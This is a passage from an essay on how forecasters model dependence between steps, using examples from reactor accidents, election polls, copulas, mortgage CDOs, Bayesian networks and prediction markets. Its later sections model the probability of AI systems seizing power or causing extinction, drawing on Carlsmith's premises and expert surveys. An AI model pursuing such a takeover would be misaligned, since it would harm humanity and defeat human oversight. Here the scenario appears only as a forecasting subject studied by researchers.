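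Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011 after one tsunami knocked out their backup power, so the meltdowns could be counted as one accident or three. Suppose the true rate is one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which predicts 0.7 in 14,400 reactor-years, and that only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count. If Fukushima is one accident, the chance of seeing three or more is about 4%. If it is three, the total is five, and the chance of five or more seems to be about 0.1%. The 4% is the fairer figure, because the second calculation treats three meltdowns with one cause as three separate pieces of evidence, which is the error that common-cause models exist to prevent. The 4% still counts against the 1975 estimate, but not against EPRI's worst case, since a rate four times higher predicts about three accidents.

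The accident record is a weak test of how analysts treated dependence in particular. The 1975 team examined two American reactors in detail, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of another type. Some of the gap also comes from dangers that analysts left out or judged negligible, such as fires and earthquakes, whose treatment the 1978 reviewers had already doubted. These are shared drivers too, but a better value of β for a pair of pumps would not have added them to the calculation. WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* reports manufacturers' figures of one core melt in 1.6 million or 2 million reactor-years for the newest designs, but no fleet has run long enough to check them.

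### The 2016 election as a scored test

Elections offer a cleaner comparison because several forecasters publish a probability for the same event and the result arrives on a known day. In a US presidential forecast, the components are the states and the shared driver is polling error. In 2016, nearly all swing-state polls overstated Hillary Clinton's support by two to six points (Quanta Magazine, 2016).

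FiveThirtyEight let errors in different states move together and gave Clinton about a 70% chance, while Reuters did not and gave her 90%, according to Quartz's *The polls didn't fail, we just chose to ignore the math*. The New York Times forecast, The Upshot, gave her 85%, according to WORLD's *Pollsters are last night's biggest losers*. The simulation by Denain and colleagues shows the result of full independence, with a separate error in every state. The Brier score in the last column is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

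| Forecast | Chance of a Clinton win | Chance of a Trump win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 29% | 0.50 |
| The Upshot | 85% | 15% | 0.72 |
| Reuters | 90% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Independent state errors | over 99% | under 1% | at least 0.98 |

The state forecasts show the mechanism more directly. On election morning FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin, according to Chance's *Epic Fail?*. He won all three states, which would have had a 0.8% chance if the results were independent. With the same three figures and a ρ of 0.8, the one-factor formula gives about 10%.

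The models with a shared error scored better, but one election is little evidence. FiveThirtyEight gave the actual result 2.9 times the probability that Reuters gave it, so someone who had trusted the two models equally beforehand should now favour FiveThirtyEight by about three to one. The evidence against fully independent errors is much stronger, at 29 to one or more. A forecaster who ignored the polls and said 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all the others, because a single upset rewards caution. The models also differed in other ways, such as how they handled undecided voters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shared error.

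Counting the fifty states separately does not enlarge the sample much, because their results are highly correlated. Gelman and Morris (2020) made this point about their own model in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*. Every state would have landed inside its 95% interval if Joe Biden had done slightly better, but many would have missed if he had done slightly worse. They therefore called the model's good coverage a matter of luck.

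The forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shared error, and the forecast is sensitive to that estimate. Suppose a candidate leads by three points in every state she needs, and the only error is one that all the states share. She loses 7% of the time if that error has a standard deviation of two points, 16% if it is three and 23% if it is four. Nautilus' *The Devil in the Polling Data* shows similar swings and argues that giving the public such a fragile probability is misleading. Too few presidential elections have had good state polls to settle whether two points or four is right.

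### Choosing the factor

Engineers have records of past failures and pollsters have records of past errors, but a technology forecaster has none for a chain of steps towards something that has never existed, so ρ is a judgement. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the five-step answer from 14% to 39%. That range is still much narrower than the 0 to 60% possible when nothing is known about the dependence. Reporting the answer at several values of ρ is more honest than picking one, and it follows the advice of Lewis and colleagues, who preferred bounds to a single number where the data were thin.

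The forecaster must also decide how many drivers there are. If three of the five steps depend on investment and the other two on regulation, and the two drivers are unrelated, the joint probability at ρ = 0.5 is 35% × 44% = 15%. If all five steps share one driver, it is 25%. Election modellers face the same choice when they add regional errors to a national one, as do reactor analysts when they sort components into groups that can fail together. In 2025 the NRC acknowledged that uncertainty about which components belong in these groups, and about failures shared between neighbouring reactors, could make its estimates of common-cause failure too high. In reactor control software, a component can share its code with some parts and its inputs with others. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) handles this by letting a component belong to several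 groups, each with its own β.

It also helps to name a specific driver, such as annual investment, because forecasters can look up its value each year and update the forecast. A factor called "general progress" can fit any pattern of successes after the event. Nuclear analysts are moving toward more specific causes too. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) assesses a way of estimating the alpha factors separately for each cause of failure, where the older method lumps the causes together.

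The hardest case for any common-cause factor is a direct link from one component to another. Zio (2025) separates common-cause failures from cascading ones, in which components share a load and the failure of one puts more strain on the rest, as in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Knowing that day's weather or power demand does not make the power lines independent, because each line that trips overloads its neighbours. Technologies can also be linked this way, as when a good battery cell attracts money for a factory. If it does so even in a poor year for investment, multiplying the two probabilities at a fixed level of investment still underestimates the chance that both succeed. Competition can cause the opposite error. If two projects compete for the same engineers, a boom improves the odds of both, but within the boom each success makes the other less likely,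 so the factor model overestimates the chance that both succeed.

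## What does a copula add, and where does it fail?

The one-factor formula is for steps that either succeed or fail. Many components are instead quantities with their own distributions, such as a cost or an opening date. A copula links these components without changing their separate distributions. It works on percentiles, so a single rule can describe how often a high cost and a long delay occur together, even though they are measured in different units. Only 10% of possible futures have a cost above the 90th percentile, and the same is true of a delay.

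The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution splits up in this way. For two quantities:

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F(x, y) is the probability that the first quantity is at most x and the second at most y. F₁ and F₂ turn x and y into percentiles, and the copula C turns the two percentiles into a joint probability. The converse also holds, so any copula combined with any marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution. If the quantities are independent, C is the product of the two percentiles. If they always rise and fall together, C is the smaller percentile, which Fréchet proved is the highest joint probability the two percentiles allow.

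Forecasters usually apply the theorem by simulation. With the most common choice, the Gaussian copula, each simulated future takes three steps:

1. Draw one value from a normal distribution for each component, with the chosen correlations between the values.
2. Turn each value into its percentile on the bell curve.
3. Read that percentile off the component's own distribution.

Suppose the cost of a battery cell is equally likely to be anything from $40 to $80 per kilowatt-hour, and the delay in opening its factory follows an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, with an average of two years. With a correlation of 0.5, the first pair of standard normal draws might be 1.0 and 0.93, which are the 84th and 82nd percentiles. Those percentiles correspond to a cost of $74 per kilowatt-hour and a delay of 3.5 years. Over thousands of draws, the cost still falls below $50 a quarter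 of the time, as the forecaster specified, but high costs and long delays tend to occur together.

The one-factor formula is a special case of this recipe. Five components have ten pairwise correlations, and the formula sets all ten to the same ρ by building every score from one shared driver. The last step of the recipe becomes a cut-off, so a component with a 60% chance succeeds when its percentile is above 40. A forecaster who sets the ten correlations separately can easily choose inconsistent values. If A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62.

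### Loosening the tie in Swiss energy scenarios

In *Low-regret pathways for the energy transition under uncertainty*, Wiest, Turan and colleagues (2026) used this recipe to test how much their results depended on a shared driver. Their model finds the cheapest way for Switzerland to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. They ran it on 1,000 scenarios built from six drivers: population, the economy, technology costs, import costs, climate change and how eco-friendly people's behaviour is. In the main runs every parameter follows its driver exactly, so when the technology driver is at the top of its range, wind turbines cost 20% more than the reference value, heat pumps 35% more and open-field solar panels 59% more in the same scenario.

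They considered this full tie a strong assumption, so in a supplementary note they re-ran all 1,000 scenarios with a looser one. Each parameter became a weighted blend of its driver and a private random value, as in the one-factor formula, with a weight on the driver of 1, 0.5 or 0. The total cost of the transition changed as follows:

| Cost 2025–2050, billion Swiss francs | Fully tied to drivers | Drawn independently |
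|---|---|---|
| Mean | 505 | 498 |
| Standard deviation | 31.6 | 23.9 |
| 5th percentile | 455 | 458 |
| 95th percentile | 557 | 538 |
| Most expensive scenario | 604 | 566 |

Nearly all the narrowing is at the expensive end, because the costliest scenarios occur only when every cost-raising parameter is unfavorable at once. The mean also fell, which could not happen if the total were a fixed sum of component costs. It probably fell because the model chooses the cheapest technologies in each scenario, and some option is usually cheap when prices vary separately.

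The tie had the opposite effect on the design of the energy system. Loosening it left the average pathway almost unchanged, but individual systems varied more, mainly in 2035 and 2040. Design depends on relative costs, which a shared driver changes little. In the fully tied runs, the most expensive heat pumps (35% above reference) always coincide with the most expensive gas boilers (40% above). Assuming independence can therefore overstate the uncertainty of a comparison, even though it understates the uncertainty of a total.

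This matters for the study's main advice, which ranks strategies by regret. Regret is the extra cost of a strategy compared with the best choice in hindsight. As technology costs go from low to high, the average regret of electrifying heating early rises from 1.9 to 5.6 billion francs, while the average regret of keeping gas boilers and removing the carbon dioxide falls from 4.3 to 1.7 billion. Wiest and colleagues did not recalculate regret with the looser tie. In their central scenario, gas boilers disappear from decentralised heating by 2050 if heat pumps are just 10% cheaper to install, so the ranking could change once the two prices can diverge.

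### A test on inflation and growth forecasts

No one can yet check the Swiss scenarios against outcomes, but economic forecasts can be checked within a year or two. Mogliani and Odendahl (2025), in *Density Forecast Transformations*, a Banque de France working paper, studied forecasters who publish a separate distribution for each coming month or quarter and then need one for the whole year. The components are successive periods of the same series. Weak quarters tend to follow weak quarters, so treating the periods as independent makes the annual distribution too narrow.

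To make the correction, they find the percentile at which the outcome fell in each of the forecaster's past forecasts. They then measure how these percentiles correlate across horizons, for example between forecasts one and two quarters ahead, and put the correlations into a Gaussian copula. The copula leaves the separate forecasts unchanged.

They scored the results with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a whole forecast distribution lies from the outcome, with a version that gives more weight to the tails, and with a score for the forecast's 10th percentile alone. The table gives the improvement over assuming independence, for US data:

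| Series | Forecasts scored | Whole distribution | Tails | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inflation | 37 years, 1986–2022 | 9% | 21% | 28% |
| Annual GDP growth | 14 years, 2002–2015 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 25% |
| Random pairs of 101 monthly series | 1,300 exercises, 2005–2019 | up to about 5% | up to about 10% | not given |

The inflation result is the most convincing because its gains are statistically significant at the 1% level, and the version that assumed independence assigned zero probability to the inflation rates that occurred in 2001 and 2011. The sample for GDP is too short for a formal test. All the exercises used revised data instead of the figures available at the time, though this should affect both methods alike.

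In simulations where successive quarters were nearly unrelated, the copula did slightly worse than assuming independence, because estimating the correlations added noise. Simulated gains were also slightly smaller with 25 past quarters of data than with 50 or more, and forecasters of new technologies seldom have even 25 scored forecasts. The study covers macroeconomic series and measures the link between one period and the next, which is easier to estimate than a link between a cell's cost and a factory's delay.

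### When extremes coincide

A Gaussian copula has a weakness in the tails. At any correlation below 1, the link between two components fades as outcomes become more extreme, until the worst cases are almost independent. In statistical terms, it lacks tail dependence, which is the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together.

The Student-t copula has it. The recipe is the same, except that in each simulated future all the normal values are divided by one shared random number before they become percentiles. When that number happens to be small, every component moves far from its centre at once. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how often this happens, and a low setting makes joint extremes more common. The table gives the chance that a second component has an equally extreme outcome once the first has had one:

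| Dependence | 1-in-20 outcome | 1-in-100 outcome | 1-in-1,000 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | 24% | 13% | 5% |
| Student-t copula, correlation 0.5, 4 degrees of freedom | 34% | 29% | 26% |

Two 1-in-100 outcomes coincide about once in 10,000 futures under independence, 13 times under the Gaussian copula and 29 times under the Student-t. The Student-t copula has some tail dependence even at zero correlation, so setting its correlation to zero does not make the outcomes independent.

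The choice between the two copulas matters much less when each step's probability is near 50%. Five steps at 50% each, with a correlation of 0.5, all succeed exactly one time in six under either copula, because dividing the five scores by the same positive number does not change which are above zero. The choice matters for cost overruns and for chains of very likely steps, where failure is rare.

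The Student-t copula gives every pair of components the same degrees of freedom and makes joint booms as likely as joint slumps. A vine copula avoids both restrictions by building the joint distribution from copulas for pairs of components. With three components, a forecaster chooses one copula for A and B, another for B and C, and a third for A and C given B. Each can be of a different kind, so the model can let two costs rise together in a shortage but fall separately. The drawback is the number of copulas to choose. Five components need ten, and the last describes how two components depend on each other given the other three. Twenty years of annual data contain on average only 0.2 outcomes of the 1-in-100 kind, so a forecaster can rarely tell from data alone which assumption about the tails is right.

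### Probabilities that are already conditional

A copula joins marginal distributions, so a forecaster who gives it conditional probabilities counts the dependence twice. The five conditional probabilities in the earlier chain-rule example, which rise from 60% to 90%, multiply to 25.7%, which already includes all the dependence. Entering them into the one-factor formula with ρ = 0.5 gives 43%. The forecaster can't detect the mistake from the output alone, because 43% is a possible answer for five steps whose marginal probabilities really are that high.

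It is easy to add a copula to conditional probabilities by mistake, because a list of probabilities looks the same whether or not they are conditional. Carlsmith's six premises are explicitly conditional, so it is correct to multiply their probabilities without a copula. If a forecaster suspects that the conditional figures are too low because people under-correct, it is better to revise those figures than to use a copula, which would add an unknown amount of dependence to the unknown amount already there.

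Mogliani and Odendahl warn that a joint distribution of quantities can be wrong if the separate forecasts it combines rest on different information. For example, someone might forecast a cell's cost assuming strong investment and a factory's delay assuming nothing about investment. No copula makes those two forecasts compatible, so the forecaster has to base both on the same information before joining them.

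### Mortgage securities before 2008

The most expensive failure of a copula model involved bonds made from American home loans. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and divided the claims on the repayments into layers, or tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the top one, rated AAA, lost money only after those below it had been wiped out. Rating agencies assessed these mortgage-backed securities with statistical models of the loans and historical stress scenarios, without an explicit copula.

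The Gaussian copula was used one level up. Banks bought middling tranches, often rated BBB, and divided the payments on them into tranches again. This created a kind of collateralised debt obligation (CDO), most of which was rated AAA. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate from October 2008 that CDOs of this general type accounted for $290 billion of $1.4 trillion in losses, the largest category.

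According to Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, one leading agency set its AAA standard at the loss that a pool should exceed no more often than AAA corporate bonds had defaulted in the past. MacKenzie reports that default events nevertheless occurred at about 30% of the mortgage-based CDOs issued in 2005, over 40% of those from the first half of 2006 and over 70% of those from the second half. Such an event typically means that the pool is worth less than the face value of its AAA tranches. These percentages count whole CDOs, so they don't give the default rate of the AAA tranches. But of 30 AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 later fell to junk ratings.

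The AAA tranches of ordinary subprime mortgage securities did much better, losing only 0.42% on average by December 2013, compared with 2.2% for AAA securities backed by prime mortgages. These figures come from Ospina and Uhlig, and the statistician Gelman (2018) quotes them in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited*. Gelman had used such bonds as an example of a bad bet and accepted that he may have been wrong. Commenters on his post replied that the recovery came just before losses reached the AAA tranches, and that nobody could have known in 2009 that it would.

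The CDO ratings depended heavily on one input, the correlation between mortgage securities. Standard & Poor's used 0.3, and Moody's used a similar figure. An interviewee told MacKenzie that 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB tranches unprofitable to create. The 0.3 figure came partly from the rules for corporate debt. It seemed cautious because one estimate for 1995–2002 put the correlation between losses on mortgage pools at 0.06, but house prices did not fall nationally in those years.

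Around 2006, specialists at one agency tried modelling the underlying mortgages directly with the simplest Gaussian copula. They set the correlation between mortgages at 0.3 to 0.4 and found a correlation of about 0.8 between the BBB tranches. They weren't responsible for rating these CDOs and never wrote up the result.

The jump from 0.3 to 0.8 comes from pooling, which averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers and leaves the shared driver, here the national housing market. If any two mortgages correlate at 0.3 through one driver, the average scores of two separate pools of 1,000 mortgages correlate at more than 0.99. The agencies therefore gave credit for diversification twice, once when they rated each mortgage security and again when they rated the CDO that held them.

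A simple calculation separates the effect of the copula from the effect of its inputs. In a very large pool of BBB tranches, the driver alone determines what share of them default. Under the Gaussian copula, the chance that more than half default is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is each tranche's own default probability. The values of 5% and 20% below are illustrative:

| Copula | Correlation | Each tranche's default probability | Chance that more than half default |
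|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.3 | 5% | 0.13% |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.3 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Gaussian | 0.8 | 5% | 3.3% |
| Gaussian | 0.3 | 20% | 6.2% |
| Gaussian | 0.8 | 20% | 17% |

Changing the copula multiplies the risk by about 7, correcting the correlation multiplies it by about 25, and raising the default probability multiplies it by nearly 50. These factors depend on the chosen figures, but the specialists' experiment supports the same ordering, because a Gaussian copula applied to the mortgages themselves revealed the danger. The agencies did look through to the underlying debts when they rated CDOs made from tranches of corporate CDOs. MacKenzie reports that this made them less profitable to create, and their market stayed far smaller.

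Commercial pressure also affected the inputs. Griffin and Tang compared the assumptions that an agency's ratings team and its monitoring team made about 355 CDOs. Both teams used the same model. The monitoring team's measure of correlation was 14.9% higher on average, and it judged the assets to be at least one rating notch worse in 36.8% of cases and better in only 9.9%. CDOs with larger gaps between the two teams' assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. But adopting the monitoring team's figures would have cut the AAA share of a typical CDO only from 67.5% to 66%, so most of the error came from assumptions that both teams shared. The agency also gave AAA ratings to considerably more debt than its own model justified.

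## When is a scenario tree or a network the better tool?

A copula or a one-factor formula produces one joint distribution before anything has happened. Forecasters often also need to know what probabilities to assign in two years, when the first results are in and the later steps are still to come. A scenario tree includes these probabilities because it is a branching set of futures in which each later probability depends on the branch taken so far.

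For the five steps at 60% each, the first fork can be the shared driver, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Each step then has a 90% chance of success on the favourable branch and a 30% chance on the unfavourable one. These are the same figures the two disagreeing experts gave earlier, but the fork now represents a fact about the world. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, and all five succeed in about 30% of futures. The chance that all five fail also rises, from 1% under independence to 8%.

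Each result changes the odds on the driver, and through them the odds on every later step:

| Results so far | Chance that the driver is favourable | Chance that the next step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| First step succeeded | 75% | 75% |
| First two succeeded | 90% | 84% |
| First three succeeded | 96% | 88% |
| First four succeeded | 99% | 89% |
| First step failed | 12.5% | 37.5% |

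One success turns even odds into three to one for the favourable branch, as with the two experts. A failure moves the forecast further than a success does, because it is seven times as likely on the unfavourable branch (70%) as on the favourable one (10%).

This matters to a sponsor who can stop partway. Suppose the first step costs $10 million, the other four cost $30 million together, and success at all five pays $100 million. Committing $40 million at the start loses money on average, since the expected payoff is $30 million. But after one success, the chance of completing the other four is 49%, so the expected payoff of $49 million justifies spending the remaining $30 million. A sponsor who decides in two stages therefore expects to gain about $1.6 million. If the steps were independent, the chance after one success would be 13%, too low to justify continuing, so the sponsor would not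 begin.

A forecaster who only wants to know whether all five steps will succeed does not need a whole tree. The chain rule uses five conditional probabilities, all on one path. The other branches are worth drawing when a failed step does not end the process, when an early result will change a decision, or when several routes lead to the same outcome.

### From a tree to a network

A scenario tree grows quickly. One driver and five yes-or-no steps produce 64 endpoints, and twenty steps produce about two million. With five steps, a forecaster who treated every fork separately would have to supply 63 probabilities. The tree above needed only 11, one for the driver and two for each step, because the steps are independent once the driver is known.

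A Bayesian network records just those numbers. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. The arrows may not form a loop. The diagram is compact because, once the values of a variable's parents are known, the variable is independent of everything that does not descend from it (Martin, 2026, *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*). Leaving out an arrow is therefore an assumption that the forecaster has to be able to defend.

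A network can include direct links between components, which a model with only a common cause leaves out. Suppose investment is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a new battery cell works in 80% of strong futures and 40% of weak ones. The factory also opens on time in 80% of strong futures and 40% of weak ones, but a working cell improves its chances. When investment is strong, the factory opens on time 85% of the time if the cell works and 60% if it doesn't. When investment is weak, those figures are 55% and 30%. Both succeed in 45% of futures, compared with 40% in a model where investment is the only link and 36% if the two are treated as independent. Adding the direct link from cell to factory increases the number of probabilities the model needs from five to seven.

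Each yes-or-no parent added to a step in a network doubles the number of probabilities to estimate. A step with two such parents needs four, and a step with six needs 64, most of them for combinations that nobody has ever observed. Networks therefore suit problems with many variables in which each depends on only a few others. If everything affects everything else, the network needs as many probabilities as the tree.

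### Cross-impact analysis

Technology forecasters were estimating such links before Bayesian networks existed. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966, after making a forecasting game for Kaiser Aluminum. The analyst lists possible events, gives each a probability, and fills in a square matrix with estimates of how much each event would raise or lower the probability of each of the others.

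A computer then picks an event at random, uses its probability to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. In an early version, when an event happens that encourages another, the other event's probability P rises by a × P × (1 − P), where a is larger if the link is strong and if the first event happens early in the period. With P at 60% and a at 0.25, the new probability is 66%. The computer continues until it has decided every event, then repeats the run many times. An event's revised probability is the share of runs in which it happens.

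The matrix is easy to fill in with inconsistent numbers. If event A has a 60% chance and event B 30%, and B's occurrence would raise A to 90%, then A's occurrence must raise B to 45%, because the chance of both happening is 27%. People who judge the two links separately rarely give consistent answers. The starting probability of 60% may also already allow for the chance that B happens. If it does, the simulation counts the link twice, which is the same mistake as adding a copula to conditional probabilities. The matrix covers only pairs of events, which is not enough to determine how three or more behave together.

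Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance method, published in 2006, avoids the problem by not using probabilities. Analysts choose a set of factors, such as investment or regulation, and a few possible states for each. They score how far each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. A scenario is consistent if no factor would get a higher total score by switching states while the others stay the same. With ten factors of three states each, a computer can check all 59,049 combinations, but people have to supply 810 scores. The method produces a short list of consistent scenarios but doesn't estimate which are more likely.

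### Markets that trade on links

DAGGRE and SciCast, two prediction markets run from George Mason University, let a crowd supply the conditional probabilities. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012), which describes the method behind DAGGRE, notes that ordinary markets don't account for dependence between events. In a combinatorial market, traders can also bet on combinations of events, such as one party winning both Ohio and Pennsylvania, or on one event given another.

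Suppose the market gives a 60% chance that the factory opens on time if the cell works, and a trader raises that to 80%. Under the rule that both markets used, the trader's gain or loss is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. With a scale of 100 points, if the cell works, the trader gains 29 points if the factory is on time and loses 69 if it is late. If the cell fails, the trader neither gains nor loses. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, point out that only this rule leaves the probability of the condition unchanged, so an expert on factories can bet without having a view on cells.

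A Bayesian network stored the joint distribution, and every trade updated all the connected questions. *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!*, a post by Robin Hanson of the DAGGRE team, reported that a laptop could handle a thousand variables in a fraction of a second if the links were sparse enough. Hanson conceded that people's real best answers do not fit a network that sparse. One reader thought US elections were a particularly bad case because the results depend so heavily on one another. SciCast let its users add links, but required larger bets to create links that needed more computing.

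*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) reports that DAGGRE covered foreign events from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 claims open at a time and some 300 users a month. DAGGRE added conditional trading only in its final months. Its replacement, SciCast, covered science and technology, with questions such as when someone would demonstrate a working graphene-based nano-antenna. *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) reports that SciCast collected 130,000 probabilities from 10,000 participants on 1,200 variables over 540 days. Those variables form more than 700,000 possible pairs, so most of the possible links cannot have received even one forecast.

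Across 619 completed questions, SciCast's average error was 0.3, where 0 is perfect and a coin toss scores 0.5. The error was 0.1 from November 2014 to March 2015, when SciCast offered prizes for accuracy, though the questions open in those months may also have been easier. The prizes were $2,250 in shopping credit for each of the top 15 forecasters and $225 for each of the next 135 (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, *SciCast*, 2015). In independent tests, SciCast beat existing accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%, according to *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, a poster from IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that paid for the project.

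None of these figures isolates the effect of the conditional links. A market with 10,000 participants might beat the benchmarks without them, and the 40% is a best case. A clean test would have the same crowd forecast the same questions with and without conditional trading. The closest tests are laboratory experiments. In *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009) compared simple markets with two combinatorial kinds and with pooled individual reports. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that laboratory experiments had confirmed the accuracy of such markets, but he had invented the trading rule and the outcome spaces were small.

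Martin's study used networks differently, to link features of each forecast, such as its distance from the consensus and the forecaster's record. It drew on 694,442 forecasts of 303 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. A weighted and recalibrated average of the crowd's forecasts beat the more complex networks, although Martin had expected the opposite. The networks contained no links between events, so we can infer little about scenario trees from this result, but it is a reason not to assume that a more complex structure will forecast better.

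### Conditional trees for AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute used trees for another purpose, to find out which near-term questions are worth asking. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier questions. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events that would shift that probability substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree.

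The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen. A question is informative if its answer is expected to change beliefs a lot, so a question about a shocking but nearly impossible event scores low. For example, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might give an event a 20% chance, and expect to move to 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Off-the-cuff answers would often fail this check.

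For events due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). For 2050–2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best of them asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffectual response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

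The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because the team wrote its questions to bear on extinction and the platforms did not. More importantly, it measures how far eight people expect to change their minds. If Yudkowsky is right that people revise less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one, these expected changes are too small. The team will get its first real evidence of whether the forecasters move as they predicted in 2030, when questions begin to resolve. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put four of the most informative questions to the public, each paired with the extinction question. McCaslin and colleagues say the method's main drawback is the labour it takes, and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview.

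### Carlsmith's argument as a network

Carlsmith's six premises about AI systems seizing power form a single path, and several people have rebuilt them with more structure. The MTAIR project used Analytica, a program for drawing influence diagrams, which automatically passes probabilities from one node to the next. Users can enter their own probabilities, and a second layer of uncertainty represents the spread of expert opinion. The team also treated general scepticism about long arguments as a competing "expert" alongside the detailed model.

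A workshop on the model exposed a weakness in its single path of premises. Premise 3 is that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. That could be true in a world where careful developers have safe systems and reckless rivals do not, in one where early accidents have provoked a strong response, or in one where a dangerous system appears without warning. Anyone giving a probability for premise 4 has to average over all these worlds in their head. Participants wanted to split premise 3 into the questions of whether anyone builds an unsafe system and how hard it is to build a safe one. If the model branched at that point, later premises could have different probabilities on each branch.

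Another rebuilding, a Bayesian network entered in a contest on AI risk, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. Its author argued that a simple chain misleads because it hides causes. In the example given, advanced AI has a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of being built if it is, which gives 24%. Adding people's incentive to build it as a second cause lowers the answer to 17%. But the new inputs imply a 56% chance of building it if feasible, not 80%, and entering 56% in the chain also gives 17%. Building the network was useful because it led the forecaster to reconsider one number, but the chain rule did not cause the difference between the two answers.

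A modeller from health economics built a version that includes the order of events, which a chain cannot easily represent. In this version, a reliable solution to the safety problem or an unrelated disaster can come before catastrophe from uncontrolled AI. Each simulated future draws dates for the steps from a survey and ends with whichever of the three outcomes comes first. The surveyed median was 2054–2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for a solution, so a model built on medians would always have the solution arrive too late. Including the spread of dates lowered the risk of catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. The modeller held the probabilities of the steps fixed, so the whole difference came from timing.

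The simulation also appears to draw the dates of the danger and the solution independently, which affects the size of the fall. Rapid progress in AI could bring both dates forward. For example, if the danger's date is normally distributed around 2055 and the solution's around 2060, each with a standard deviation of 20 years, the solution comes first 43% of the time when the dates are independent and 35% when their correlation is 0.8. The model also treats the solution as a single event that cuts the risk to zero, which its author regarded as a weakness.

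### Stories without probabilities

Most published scenarios are a handful of detailed storylines about, say, energy use in 2100, with no probabilities attached, rather than trees of this kind. Granger Morgan and David Keith criticized this practice in *Improving the Way We Think about Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008), arguing that storylines meant to widen people's sense of what could happen are more likely to narrow it. Each added detail makes a story more vivid, so it seems more probable, even though the detail can only make it less probable. A vivid story also makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome.

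A detailed scenario can seem more probable than the broader event that includes it, and people can underestimate causes that a tree leaves out. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. Those asked about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a probability about three times as high as those asked about a break for any reason. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed branches, people raised the probability of "all other problems" by much less than they should have. Trees with probabilities are open to this error too, because nothing in the diagram shows that a branch is missing.

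Some scenario builders have argued against assigning probabilities to scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 and declined to rank them by likelihood. When the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in 2001 that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated measurement, whereas emissions depend on choices that societies have yet to make. Corporate planners who follow the approach of the oil company Shell say they write scenarios to challenge managers' assumptions and test whether a strategy would work in several futures. They worry that if scenarios came with probabilities, managers would plan for the most likely one and ignore the rest.

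The reply works well for a strategy that has to succeed in every scenario. It is weaker when someone must decide how much to spend on a sea wall, because the right amount depends on how likely the high-emissions futures are. Schneider argued that readers given no probabilities will make up their own, for instance by treating all 40 scenarios as equally likely. A tree can separate the two kinds of uncertainty if the analyst leaves the forks for policy choices without probabilities, puts probabilities on the rest, such as the cost of solar panels, and reports a separate forecast for each policy.

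## Can a different breakdown of the question avoid the problem?

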